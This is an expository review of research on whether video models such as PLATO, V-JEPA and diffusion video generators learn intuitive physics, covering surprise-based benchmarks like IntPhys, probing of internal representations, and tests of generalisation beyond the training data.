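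A video model's surprise is its prediction error, the distance between what it predicted and what the video then showed. Given a possible and an impossible video, the model gets the pair right if its error is larger for the impossible one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

### PLATO, a system that starts with objects

Piloto and colleagues supplied DeepMind's PLATO system with object masks. PLATO turns each object into a short code, then predicts each object's next code from the past codes of all the objects.

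The researchers made their impossible videos by joining the start of one possible video to the end of another at a frame the two shared. Every frame, and every pair of neighbouring frames, therefore also appears in a possible video. A model cannot succeed by detecting one strange picture or a sudden jump between two frames. They tested PLATO on five concepts, with 5,000 sets of videos for each, and compared it with a model that had one code for the whole scene:

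| Concept | PLATO | Larger model without objects |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity (objects do not teleport) | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia (objects do not turn without cause) | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness (objects keep their shape and similar properties) | 66% | 49% |

The model without objects performed at chance on three concepts. Its results on the other two varied widely between random seeds, and only the continuity result was statistically significant.

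PLATO averaged 75 per cent after training on 50,000 short videos, or about 28 hours. Without training it showed no effect, so the masks alone do not explain its success. It also scored between 77 and 97 per cent on separately made videos containing rabbits, bowling pins and other shapes absent from its training videos. The infant researcher Susan Hespos, who was not involved, told Scientific American that the comparison showed that learning from experience can achieve a lot but has limits.

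Piloto and colleagues suggest that starting with objects helps mainly by keeping a model from fitting its training videos too closely. In preliminary experiments with training videos much more like the tests, the advantage of having objects was considerably smaller.

### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA, the model that Garrido and colleagues tested, receives no masks and no list of objects. Each training step works as follows:

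1. The program takes a clip of up to three seconds, made of 16 frames, and divides it into 1,568 blocks. Each block covers 16 by 16 pixels and two frames.
2. It hides large areas of the picture for the whole length of the clip.
3. An encoder network turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, called their representation.
4. A second network, the predictor, uses these lists to predict the representation of the hidden blocks.
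5. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, called the target encoder, processes the complete clip. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the target encoder's output for the hidden blocks.

In symbols, the loss is

‖ p(f(visible part)) − f′(hidden part) ‖₁

where f is the encoder, p is the predictor, f′ is the target encoder and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences.

This loss has a useless solution, in which the encoder gives the same output for every video and the predictor is always right. The slow copy helps to prevent this. At the start of training, each step sets the target encoder's weights to 99.8 per cent of their previous values plus 0.2 per cent of the current encoder's weights, so the two networks cannot quickly settle on a constant output together.

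A model that predicts pixels must predict the exact texture of a hidden patch of carpet. V-JEPA's encoder can omit such details from its representation and keep predictable ones, such as where a rolling ball is going, without anyone specifying which to keep.

The designers' choices, such as the block size and what to hide, do not specify that objects exist or persist. Which blocks the program hides also matters fairly little. When Garrido and colleagues hid 90 per cent of the blocks at random, the score on one benchmark fell by only about 5 percentage points. Hiding the end of every clip, which trains the model to predict the future, did not help.

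To measure surprise, the researchers show the trained model a few frames and have it predict the representation of the next ones. They compare the prediction with the representation of the frames that follow, then move two frames along and repeat. The video's surprise score is the average error across these predictions.

The differences are small. In tests of object permanence, average surprise was 0.570 for impossible videos and 0.560 for possible ones. Scores differed by more than this from scene to scene, so the test works best on pairs of videos that are identical apart from the impossible event.

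### Scores on three benchmarks

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three sets of videos. IntPhys, by Riochet and colleagues, contains simple simulated scenes. GRASP is also simulated but covers more concepts, and InfLevel-lab contains films of real objects. V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab.

The researchers also tested 20 untrained networks with the same design and random weights. This is a stricter baseline than 50 per cent, because flaws in a benchmark can raise the score of a network that has learned nothing. The untrained networks averaged 58 per cent on GRASP's tests of whether unsupported objects fall off a platform.

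VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly better than the untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to say which of two videos was impossible. Gemini declined to choose in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, for instance by answering that both videos were plausible, and the researchers counted this as an error. These language models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

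The researchers tested individual concepts on a medium-sized V-JEPA, trained with five random seeds:

| Benchmark and concept | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys: object permanence | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys: continuity | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys: shape constancy | 84% | 52% |
| GRASP: support | 98% | 58% |
| GRASP: gravity | 75% | 55% |
| GRASP: object permanence | 71% | 54% |
| GRASP: continuity | 65% | 55% |
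| GRASP: inertia | 62% | 54% |
| InfLevel-lab: object permanence | 72% | 53% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. The two InfLevel-lab failures are partly due to limited memory, because V-JEPA can process only a few seconds of video at a time and the tests rely on information from an earlier clip, such as whether a cup has a bottom. The failures on solidity and collision in GRASP are harder to explain. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate was too low to capture precise contact, or that objects seldom collide in the training videos.

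The scores also depend on how many frames the model sees before it predicts. On GRASP and InfLevel-lab, the researchers tried several context lengths for each concept and reported the best result. They argue that this shows whether the model has the necessary information, and they did the same for every model they compared. But choosing the best of several results on the test videos gives higher scores than a single planned test would. With the context fixed at two frames, V-JEPA scored lower but still beat chance. The IntPhys result does not depend on this choice, because the researchers used the lowest surprise over all context lengths at each starting frame.

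The private part of IntPhys, with 3,600 videos for each concept, is a stronger check. The largest V-JEPA got at most 0.3 per cent of pairs wrong on each concept. People got 12.5 per cent of pairs wrong for object permanence and 30 per cent for continuity. Riochet and colleagues' system, which had object masks, got 12 and 41 per cent wrong on the same two concepts.

V-JEPA was not trained on any of the benchmark videos, so it cannot have memorised the answers. It learned something from films of cooking and sport that carries over to simulated balls and screens. The scores alone do not show whether it learned a general rule about objects or relies on similarities to motions common in ordinary video.

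### Whether the ability was sudden

Garrido and colleagues trained the model on random samples of different sizes from a set of tutorial videos. The model always trained on the equivalent of about 30 years of video, so it repeated smaller samples more often. With a sample of 1,289 hours, it scored about as well as with the full 15 years. With 128 hours, it still got more than 70 per cent of pairs right on every IntPhys concept. Training on a smaller number of whole videos worked better than training on short pieces cut from the middle of every video, which suggests that variety of motion matters more than variety of scenes.

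Model size made only a modest difference to performance on pairs. Even the 115-million-parameter model did well, and the researchers tested no smaller model, so they could not have seen a jump from failure to success as size increased.

Size mattered more when the model had to judge single videos. For object permanence, Garrido and colleagues measured how often a possible video received a higher surprise score than an impossible one from a different scene. This happened 19 per cent of the time with the largest model and 40 per cent with the medium-sized one, compared with 24 per cent for people. Two sizes are too few to show whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

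Grokking concerns when a model generalises during training, and the paper has no data on this because it scores each model only at the end, after 90,000 steps. The model trained on 128 hours of video would be the most interesting to examine, because it went through the same videos around 2,000 times. In principle, it could have fitted them early and learned about hidden objects much later, as a small network does with an arithmetic table. To find out, researchers would need to test its checkpoints on both its training videos and new ones.

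*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) followed a V-JEPA model through training on BabyView, 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. Accuracy on IntPhys rose from about 50 per cent before training to around 55 per cent after 83,250 steps, and on the videos made for PLATO it stayed near 50. The improvement was not sudden, but it was too small to show whether a larger one would be. The model processed only about a hundredth as many clips as that of Garrido and colleagues because its batches were much smaller.

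In *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023) report better learning curves for a different kind of network. They trained models to predict simulated videos of blocks, screens and collisions, and tested them after every pass through the data to see whether they learn physical rules in the same order as children.

Children learn about stacked blocks in stages. At three months, they expect a block to stay up if it touches another one at all. By about five months they expect it to stay up only if it is on top, by six and a half months only if it overlaps enough, and by a year they also consider its shape. The model learned three of these four rules at roughly the same rate. It did second best on shape, which children learn last. It also learned three rules about hidden objects at about the same time, although children learn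 them at different ages, between two and a half and three and a half months.

The models also never made a mistake typical of infants at around eight months, who expect tall objects to stay put when something hits them. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that infants learn this when they start to move around, because most of the tall objects they encounter are walls and furniture. An earlier study by Binz and Endres did find the same order as in children, but it used simpler networks and two-dimensional scenes.

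These curves are evidence against separate stages in that model. They do not show whether the model grokked, because the researchers did not compare them with how well it had fitted its training videos.

### Harder scenes in IntPhys 2

After V-JEPA had almost solved IntPhys, several of the same researchers made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 videos in realistic surroundings with shadows, complex backgrounds and, in many cases, a moving camera. The videos test permanence, solidity, continuity and immutability (objects keep their shape). Something always hides the important event or object, often for longer than in earlier benchmarks.

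Each scene has four videos. In one example, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and it either continues straight or changes direction. It can continue straight only if the path is clear and change direction only if the brick is there. Each movement therefore appears in one possible and one impossible video, so a model can't improve its score by always finding the same movement more surprising.

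The table gives the original results. The main and held-out columns are the two parts of IntPhys 2 used for scoring:

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

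Even the low scores on the main part are slightly inflated, because Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from several settings. They think the models do badly mainly because they lack short-term memory. Camera movement does not seem to be the main cause, since the models also did badly when the camera stayed still.

In the column for the original IntPhys, Cosmos, a video generator trained to predict the future in a compressed form of the pixels, scored 85 per cent. Predicting abstract representations, as V-JEPA does, is therefore evidently not the only way to pass that test, though it may be a good one.

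According to Meta's *Leaderboard*, the answers to the held-out part are private, and developers can get a score only by submitting their results. Several studies from 2026 instead used the main part to train probes. Their figures are higher but measure something different, because a probe learns from labelled examples of possible and impossible videos.

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes judged between 55 and 68 per cent of single videos correctly across all the models used. Video generators did about as well as V-JEPA 2. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues counted a scene as correct only if both possible videos scored as more plausible than both impossible ones, which happens one time in six by guessing. Their best probe got 73.9 per cent of scenes right using VideoMAE, a pixel-predicting model, and 66.0 per cent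 using V-JEPA 2. These models therefore contain much of the information needed for the test, even though their own prediction errors hardly reflect it.

People also still score higher than models on a newer test that combines sight and sound. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) report that their own model scored 65.5 per cent on the test's basic tasks and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.3 per cent. People scored from 84 to 99 per cent, depending on the task.

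### What prediction error measures

A model's prediction error can be high because an event is impossible or because it is hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, used a falling ball to separate these two causes. The ball fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopped at that height or kept falling. Stopping is physically correct if there is a platform but impossible if there is an opening.

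V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both cases, so its error was higher when a ball landed normally on a solid platform than when it fell through. When the researchers classified every video above a single error threshold as impossible, they wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible videos.

Changes unrelated to physics also affect the error. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its model's error was reliably higher when objects teleported. Hristov and colleagues found that a colour change also raised the error of that model and two similar ones, although every object moved exactly as before.

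Xu and Cai marked the blocks in which an impossible video differs from its possible partner, and compared the error there with the error over the whole frame. With an early checkpoint of their BabyView model, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the model was right only because of errors elsewhere in the picture. A V-JEPA model trained on other children's videos scored about 80 per cent on continuity over the whole frame, but only 54 per cent in the marked blocks.

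These findings weaken claims that rest on a small advantage over chance, but they do not account for the 98 per cent score on IntPhys. That benchmark has the same four-video design as IntPhys 2, so a model whose surprise score was always higher for one kind of movement would get only half the pairs right. In Xu and Cai's tests, a large V-JEPA trained on the full mixture of videos did slightly better on continuity in the marked blocks (73 per cent) than over the whole frame (68 per cent).

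### Video from a child's point of view

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether V-JEPA would learn more from the kind of video a child sees. They trained it on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras on the heads of three children aged 6 to 32 months. They then compared it on IntPhys 2 with three other models:

| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
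|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE | The same children's recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |

Neither a child's viewpoint nor about 3,700 times as much video made a clear difference. Su and colleagues conclude that visual data alone may not be enough for current model designs. They suggest adding information about the viewer's movements and actions, since children learn partly by moving around and handling things.

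This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment gives it little support. All four models were close to chance, and a test that every model fails cannot show which training data are better. The model trained on 128 hours of tutorials got 54 per cent on IntPhys 2 but more than 70 per cent on each concept in the easier IntPhys. Its failure on the harder test may therefore come from poor memory or unfamiliar scenes rather than a lack of physical knowledge that only action could supply.

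The model trained on children's recordings also had very little training. From its saved settings, Xu and Cai calculate that it processed about 467,000 clips, or about 260 hours of video. Garrido and colleagues' models processed about 590 times as many clips, which makes the two results hard to compare. Longer training on the same recordings might not have helped, because Su and colleagues stopped early to avoid overfitting. They also acknowledge that SAYCam covers only a small part of what a child sees.

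### Whether knowledge has to be built in

Garrido and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the idea that core knowledge must be hardwired, and for machines the results do refute a strong version of that idea. V-JEPA had no object masks, tracker or physics engine, yet it made far fewer errors on IntPhys than a system that had object masks. A general learning method can therefore acquire expectations about permanence, continuity and shape that are good enough for simple scenes. The models of Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also learned several physical rules without built-in objects, though their training videos were much like their tests.

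The results do not show that infants learn in the same way. By two and a half months, an infant who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 600 hours of visual experience, more than the 128 hours of video in the smallest V-JEPA experiment. But the model went through that video about 2,000 times, and infants cannot repeat their experience in this way. Some animals show basic physical expectations from birth, and training a model on video can neither confirm nor refute this.

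These results also don't show that built-in object representations are useless. V-JEPA had no significant gain on solidity in either benchmark that tested it, while PLATO scored 72 per cent on its own solidity test. Xu and Cai tried four V-JEPA models on PLATO's benchmark, and all scored below 50 per cent on directional inertia, where PLATO scored 73 per cent. But PLATO had trained on simulated videos in the same style as the benchmark, while V-JEPA had trained on real-world videos. A fair comparison would train V-JEPA on PLATO's 300,000 videos, without the masks, and give both systems the same test.

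## What a video model represents about motion

A physics engine keeps a record of every object's state, such as the position and velocity of a rolling ball. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, give the general form that control theory uses:

ẋ = f(x, u), y = g(x)

Here x is the state, u is an outside influence such as a push, ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, and y is what a camera records. The engine uses the same x for every prediction, but most video models have no such variable built in.

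Joseph and colleagues looked for something that plays the part of x in V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, and in the pixel-predicting VideoMAE-v2.

### How a probe works

V-JEPA 2 divides a clip into blocks as V-JEPA does, and its Large version represents each block as a list of 1,024 numbers. Each of the 24 layers updates all the lists. Joseph and colleagues averaged the lists over all the blocks at each layer and fitted a linear probe:

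score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄ + b

The h terms are the averaged numbers, and the probe learns only the weights w and the constant b. If the score is correct for videos the probe was not fitted on, a weighted sum can extract the information from that layer.

A model can contain the information and still get a low score. Punzo and colleagues tested the original V-JEPA on pairs of similar videos, one plausible and one not. A linear probe got both videos right in about 48 per cent of pairs, a small neural network in 88 per cent, and a probe with its own attention in 95 per cent. A stronger probe may learn part of the task itself, so they also trained the strongest one on random labels. Its accuracy on single videos fell to about 50 per cent, so it could not have succeeded by fitting arbitrary labels.

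A high probe score does not show that the model learned the information in training. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) fitted probes to small networks that received simulated fluid flow. The probe explained 73 per cent of the variation in enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls, with an untrained network. It explained 93 per cent with a network trained to predict the flow and about 96 per cent with one trained on unphysical motion.

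A high probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose one of the 1,024 numbers encoded the brightness of the clip, and every later layer multiplied that number by zero. A probe would read the brightness perfectly, even though the number had no effect on the output. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to alter it inside the model and see whether the output changes.

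### A rise across layers

In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the probe's accuracy on IntPhys rose steeply about a third of the way through the layers, from near 50 per cent to about 85 to 95 per cent. This was true for permanence, continuity and constancy of shape. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones did not do so reliably. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output.

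Joseph and colleagues found no such rise when they used the probe to classify photographs or count objects. They did find one when they used it to detect whether a video's frames were in the right order, so the rise seems to be associated with tasks that depend on how events unfold over a whole clip.

The rise occurs across the layers of a finished model, so it is not grokking. Researchers would have to probe the same layer at successive training checkpoints to look for grokking.

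The depth of one third is not universal either. Punzo and colleagues sampled four depths and generally found the best results between the middle and the end of their models. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports agreement with Joseph and colleagues, but the best block in its version of the video generator Wan was number 22 of 30, nearly three quarters of the way through. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, found that accuracy in a small VideoMAE barely rose, from 69.8 per cent at the first layer to 70.1 per cent at the best one.

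### Speed before direction

Joseph and colleagues then made videos of a ball rolling in a straight line, seen from above, in eight directions and at seven speeds. In a second set, the ball accelerated from rest. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read direction reliably only from the transition onwards.

A physics engine would normally store a ball's horizontal and vertical velocity. If a video model did the same, speed and direction should become readable together, since both follow from those two numbers. One possible reason they do not is that a fast ball changes more of the picture than a slow one, whichever way it rolls, so a crude measure of change would be enough to estimate speed.

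The early layers contained signals about direction, but only in fragments tied to particular places in the frame. Between layers 7 and 8 of the Large model, direction suddenly became readable from single blocks, and a probe fitted on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. The transition therefore seems to turn scattered local signals into a form that no longer depends on where the ball is.

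Because velocity and acceleration become readable at the same stage, Joseph and colleagues also argue that the model does not compute acceleration from velocity. Their videos cannot really show this, because every accelerating ball started from rest and every clip lasted two thirds of a second. A ball with twice the acceleration therefore also had twice the average speed, and a probe that measured only average speed would have predicted the acceleration perfectly. A better test would vary the starting speed independently of the acceleration.

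### Separate subspaces

If the model had one reusable record of motion, it might use the same internal directions to judge what is possible and to represent the ball's path. Joseph and colleagues compared the sets of directions (subspaces) that the probes for each task relied on in the model's 1,024-dimensional activity. The average angle between the two subspaces was about 69 to 75 degrees at most depths, where 90 degrees would mean they shared nothing.

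Even unrelated subspaces overlap a little. In a space of d dimensions, a subspace of k dimensions contains, on average, a fraction k/d of any unrelated subspace. At layer 8, the probes for direction of motion covered 136 of the 1,024 dimensions, so the expected overlap was 13.3 per cent. The measured overlap was 12.9 per cent, no more than chance.

The result shows that the model stores a ball's direction separately from whether its motion is physically possible. Joseph and colleagues conclude that this rules out reuse, but the model could still use one to work out the other. Even a physics engine would keep the two separate, because a ball rolling left is no more possible than one rolling right. It would determine whether the motion is possible by comparing the predicted motion with the observed one.

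They also counted dimensions by fitting a probe, removing the directions it used, and repeating this until the probes failed. The ball's direction of motion took 40 to 50 dimensions at the transition and up to 80 near the output, whereas a physics engine needs two. Possible-or-impossible judgements took about 20. A high count can mean that the code is complicated or that the model stores the same information many times. Many neurons responded most strongly to one direction of motion, and together these directions covered the full circle, as they do in an area of the primate visual cortex.

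### Blocking attention and steering direction

At the transition, some attention heads begin to concentrate on blocks that are close together in space and time. Joseph and colleagues blocked this local attention in the transition layers and fed the model the same videos. They used the recognition of photographs from ImageNet as a control:

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
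|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 blocks away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 3 blocks and 1 time step away | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

R² is the share of the variation that the probe explains, so 1 is perfect. Photograph recognition hardly suffered, which suggests that the damage was specific to motion. But the researchers do not report blocking local attention at other depths, so the experiment does not show that the transition layers are special. The "local" range was also wide. It reached three time steps in a clip of eight, so a block in the middle of the clip could attend to only one other step.

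The two abilities also failed under different conditions. Blocking three time steps reduced the possible-or-impossible judgement almost to chance but left direction largely readable. The combined block made direction nearly unreadable but harmed the judgement less. Both abilities evidently depend on attention in these layers, but in different ways.

In a second experiment, Joseph and colleagues changed the activity at layer 8 so that balls rolling in all eight directions would register as rolling in one chosen direction. They measured the result with a separate probe, fitted on different videos. Before the change, the probe's reading differed from the chosen direction by 82.9 degrees on average. This error was still more than 50 degrees when they changed the activity along the directions of one to five probes, but fell to 11.9 degrees when they used 20.

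The separate probe is a good control because it shows that the change was not specific to the probes used to make it. But Joseph and colleagues did not test whether V-JEPA 2 then predicted that the ball would continue in the new direction, so they showed that they could change the representation but not that the model uses it. Alam's experiment is weaker still, because Alam pushed VideoMAE's activity along a probe's own direction and then measured the effect with the same probe, whose output was bound to change.

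### Physical quantities inside video generators

Video generators allow a more direct test because researchers can watch their output. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed three diffusion models with 5 to 14 billion parameters: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They made simulated videos of balls rolling, colliding or flying through the air, added noise to them, and recorded the models' activations as the models removed the noise.

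They also fitted probes to the models' input, to see what could be read from it before the models processed it. The strength of gravity was a good test because no single frame shows it. A probe explained only 7 to 12 per cent of the variation in gravity from one time step of the clean compressed video, but 41 to 81 per cent from the models' activity at the same step. The models must have combined information from several moments.

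The information was concentrated at the ball. Averaging the activity over a small disc around it, covering 1 to 2 per cent of the picture, gave better readings than averaging over the whole picture. This localised signal is closer to a physics engine's object-by-object record than V-JEPA 2's widely spread direction signal is, although the researchers had to tell the probe where the ball was.

To test whether the models used the information, Kneifl and colleagues chose random seeds that produced a ball rolling left and pushed the activity towards "right" early in generation. In all three models, this reversed the ball more often than a written instruction did, which worked for 30 per cent of seeds in Wan, 4 per cent in Open-Sora and 1.7 per cent in CogVideoX. When they pushed towards "left" as a control, no ball changed direction. These results are better evidence than a second probe's reading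 because they are measured in the video itself. But the test covers only left and right, and the researchers found no workable way to steer other quantities.

Elsewhere, what is readable and what has an effect often differ:

- Modgil found a direction in several small networks that predicted one property of a fluid's flow almost perfectly. Pushing the activity along it barely changed the flow that the networks drew.
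- *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that adding noise to blocks 3 to 5 of Wan did the most damage to the plausibility of its videos, although plausibility was easiest to read at block 22. Noise in an early block also disturbs every later one, so the early blocks may look more important than they are.
- Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, trained small models on a simulated robot finger pushing objects that looked the same but differed in drag. One model's activity revealed the drag almost perfectly, yet it predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. In another, drag was harder to read, but the predicted glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate.

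### One physical state or many heuristics

Joseph and colleagues think the models build a separate, widely distributed representation for each task, on top of shared processing of space and time. They interpret their results as evidence against a compact physical state that serves every task. Their account resembles the view in cognitive science that people judge physical events with rules of thumb rather than a mental physics engine.

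Such a representation can still be learned structure. The network that learned modular addition also spread its numbers redundantly over several circles, and it added correctly. The important test is whether the representation works for cases the model has not stored, and there is some evidence that it does. In V-JEPA 2, a probe for direction worked in parts of the picture where it had not been fitted. Kneifl and colleagues fitted probes on one scene and tested them after replacing the ball with a drinks can, changing the floor, moving the camera or adding more balls. They adjusted only the scale and offset of the probes' output, using ten videos of each new scene. The typical R² fell from 0.98 to 0.88 in Wan and from 0.98 to 0.91 in CogVideoX.

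There is also reason to expect such representations to fail in unfamiliar scenes. A physics engine has a correct velocity available for every prediction, but a model that builds a separate representation for each task may get one right and another wrong, as Tan and colleagues' first model did with drag. The typical R² of Open-Sora's probes fell from 0.84 in the original scenes to 0.30 in the changed ones.

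A model may also succeed for the wrong reason. Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of the IntPhys 2 videos. For one version of V-JEPA 2, the strongest probe scored 60.8 per cent both before and after shuffling, so it must have relied on cues that do not depend on frame order.

Probes are poorly suited to deciding between these possibilities. As Kneifl and colleagues point out, probes read physical states, such as a ball's speed at one moment, and do not test whether the model applies the law that connects one state to the next. Joseph and colleagues also fitted and tested their probes on the same seven speeds, so their results do not show how V-JEPA 2 would represent a faster ball.

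## Models trained on simulated motion

Several groups have trained models from scratch on simulations to test whether a model applies a law of motion beyond the cases in its training data. The researchers choose every speed, size and mass in these simulations.

### Balls at familiar and unfamiliar speeds

Kang and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional world of 10 by 10 units. One set of videos shows a ball moving horizontally at constant speed, another shows two balls of different sizes colliding head-on without losing energy, and a third shows a ball thrown sideways and falling under gravity. The researchers trained diffusion models with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million parameters on datasets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. A separate network, already trained on ordinary images and video, compressed the frames. Its weights stayed fixed, so only the diffusion model had to learn about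 motion.

In the training videos, the balls moved at 1 to 4 units per second and had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units. The out-of-distribution tests changed the speed (to at most 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6), the radius (to between 0.3 and 0.6 or between 1.5 and 2), or both.

To score a generated video, a program located each ball by its coloured pixels, worked out its velocity in every frame and compared this with the simulator's value. The error is the average difference:

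e = (1 / (N·|T|)) · Σᵢ Σₜ |vᵢₜ − v̂ᵢₜ|

Here N is the number of balls, |T| is the number of usable frames, vᵢₜ is the velocity of ball i at time t in the generated video, and v̂ᵢₜ is its true velocity. Reading velocities from pixels is slightly inaccurate, so even the simulator's own videos of constant motion have an error of 0.010.

For constant motion within the training range, the smallest model had an error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 videos. The 310-million-parameter model, trained on 3 million videos, reached 0.012, which is almost as low as the measurement allows. Outside the range, the same model had an error of 0.427. Over the 2.9 seconds the model has to generate, a steady error of 0.012 would misplace the ball by less than half a pixel, while an error of 0.427 would misplace it by about 16 pixels, an eighth of the picture's width.

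Training on more data did not consistently reduce out-of-distribution error, which was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 for the 89.5-million-parameter model on the three sizes of dataset. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. On their project page, Kang and colleagues conclude that video generation "fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling".

The researchers also left gaps inside the training range. When the training speeds were 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, a ball that started at a speed between these ranges tended to speed up or slow down towards one of them. With a narrower gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. In the collision videos, it did well on missing combinations of speeds as long as the training data surrounded them, even when the gap was large. The models therefore interpolate well when the training examples are close enough to the test case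 or surround it, but they do not extrapolate.

### Whether longer training would have helped

A model that fails outside its training range after 100,000 steps might still learn the law later, as a small arithmetic network does. Kang and colleagues report that a model trained for 300,000 steps performed about as well as one trained for 100,000. This is fairly weak evidence against delayed generalisation.

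Tripling the training time is a small extension for grokking. In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, the network needed nearly 1,000 times as many steps to generalise as to fit its training data. Kang and colleagues also used very little weight decay, which shrank each weight by at most 0.0001 per cent per step, a thousandth of the rate in Truong and colleagues' main experiments. At that rate, 300,000 steps would shrink a weight by only about a quarter. Some networks grok without weight decay, but if these video models needed it, this run would have been much too short to show grokking.

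In 100,000 steps, a model goes through the dataset of 30,000 videos about 850 times, but through the dataset of 3 million only 8 or 9 times. Grokking is therefore most likely in models trained on the smallest dataset, but a thorough search would have to continue training for millions of steps.

Even then, the error outside the range might not fall. An arithmetic network is tested on missing cells from the same table, and the models of Kang and colleagues had already passed the equivalent test, on new videos within the training range. The published errors come only from fully trained models, so it is unknown whether the models passed early or late in training. A rule that works only for speeds between 1 and 4 fits the training data as well as the true law does, so further training would favour the law only if the network could represent it more easily, for example with smaller weights.

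### New combinations of objects

More data did help the models deal with new combinations. Kang and colleagues tested this with PHYRE, a simulator of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which objects fall, roll and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as a jar, a bar or a standing stick. Of the 70 possible combinations, the researchers kept 10 for testing and used up to 60 for training, with 100,000 videos of each. They trained each model for a million steps.

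Measuring velocities was impractical because the scenes were too cluttered, so ten people judged whether each video obeyed the laws of physics. The table shows the percentage they considered abnormal:

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal, familiar combinations | Abnormal, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
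| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The six combinations in the smallest training set included every pair of object types, but the model still failed on most new groups of four. Typical errors in the later models' videos included balls that vanished and rigid bars that broke and then rejoined.

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the amount of data. This is plausible, and Sethi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with image generators. But the number of videos rose together with the number of combinations, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. Doing so would require comparing 6 million videos of six combinations with 6 million videos of sixty. The judges' ratings were also a looser test than the velocity error, since a video could look plausible and still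 show the wrong outcome.

In simpler scenes, the models could combine whole events. One model was trained on some videos of a blue square moving while a red ball stood still, and others of the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. It correctly generated both movements at once. In another test, where the training videos never showed a red ball bouncing, the ball sometimes disappeared after a collision in the generated videos.

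### Answering by imitation

Kang and colleagues argue that their models generalise outside the range by imitating similar training videos. They take this idea of case-based generalisation from a study of language models, *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), in which Hu, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on tasks such as adding two numbers from 0 to 99. When they chose the test sums at random from the whole table, the model got all of them right. They then held back a square of 441 sums around 50 + 50 and trained the model on all the others, more than 95 per cent of the table. Accuracy fell sharply inside the square, although a model that had learned to add should not need to see the neighbouring sums.

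Hu and colleagues also left cases out of the training data in a modular-addition experiment where networks normally grok. Accuracy on the missing cases still rose after the network had fitted its training data, but it stayed far below the training accuracy. Nanda and colleagues had left out cases at random, so their training data included examples from every part of the addition table. Even a network that groks may therefore need examples from across the table to learn the rule properly.

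To look for imitation in video models, Kang and colleagues trained one model only on videos of balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4. They trained a second model on the same videos and their mirror images, in which the balls move from right to left. They then gave each model three frames of a slower ball moving right, at a speed of 1 to 2.5. The first model tended to make the ball move too fast, and the second sometimes reversed the ball's direction immediately after the three frames.

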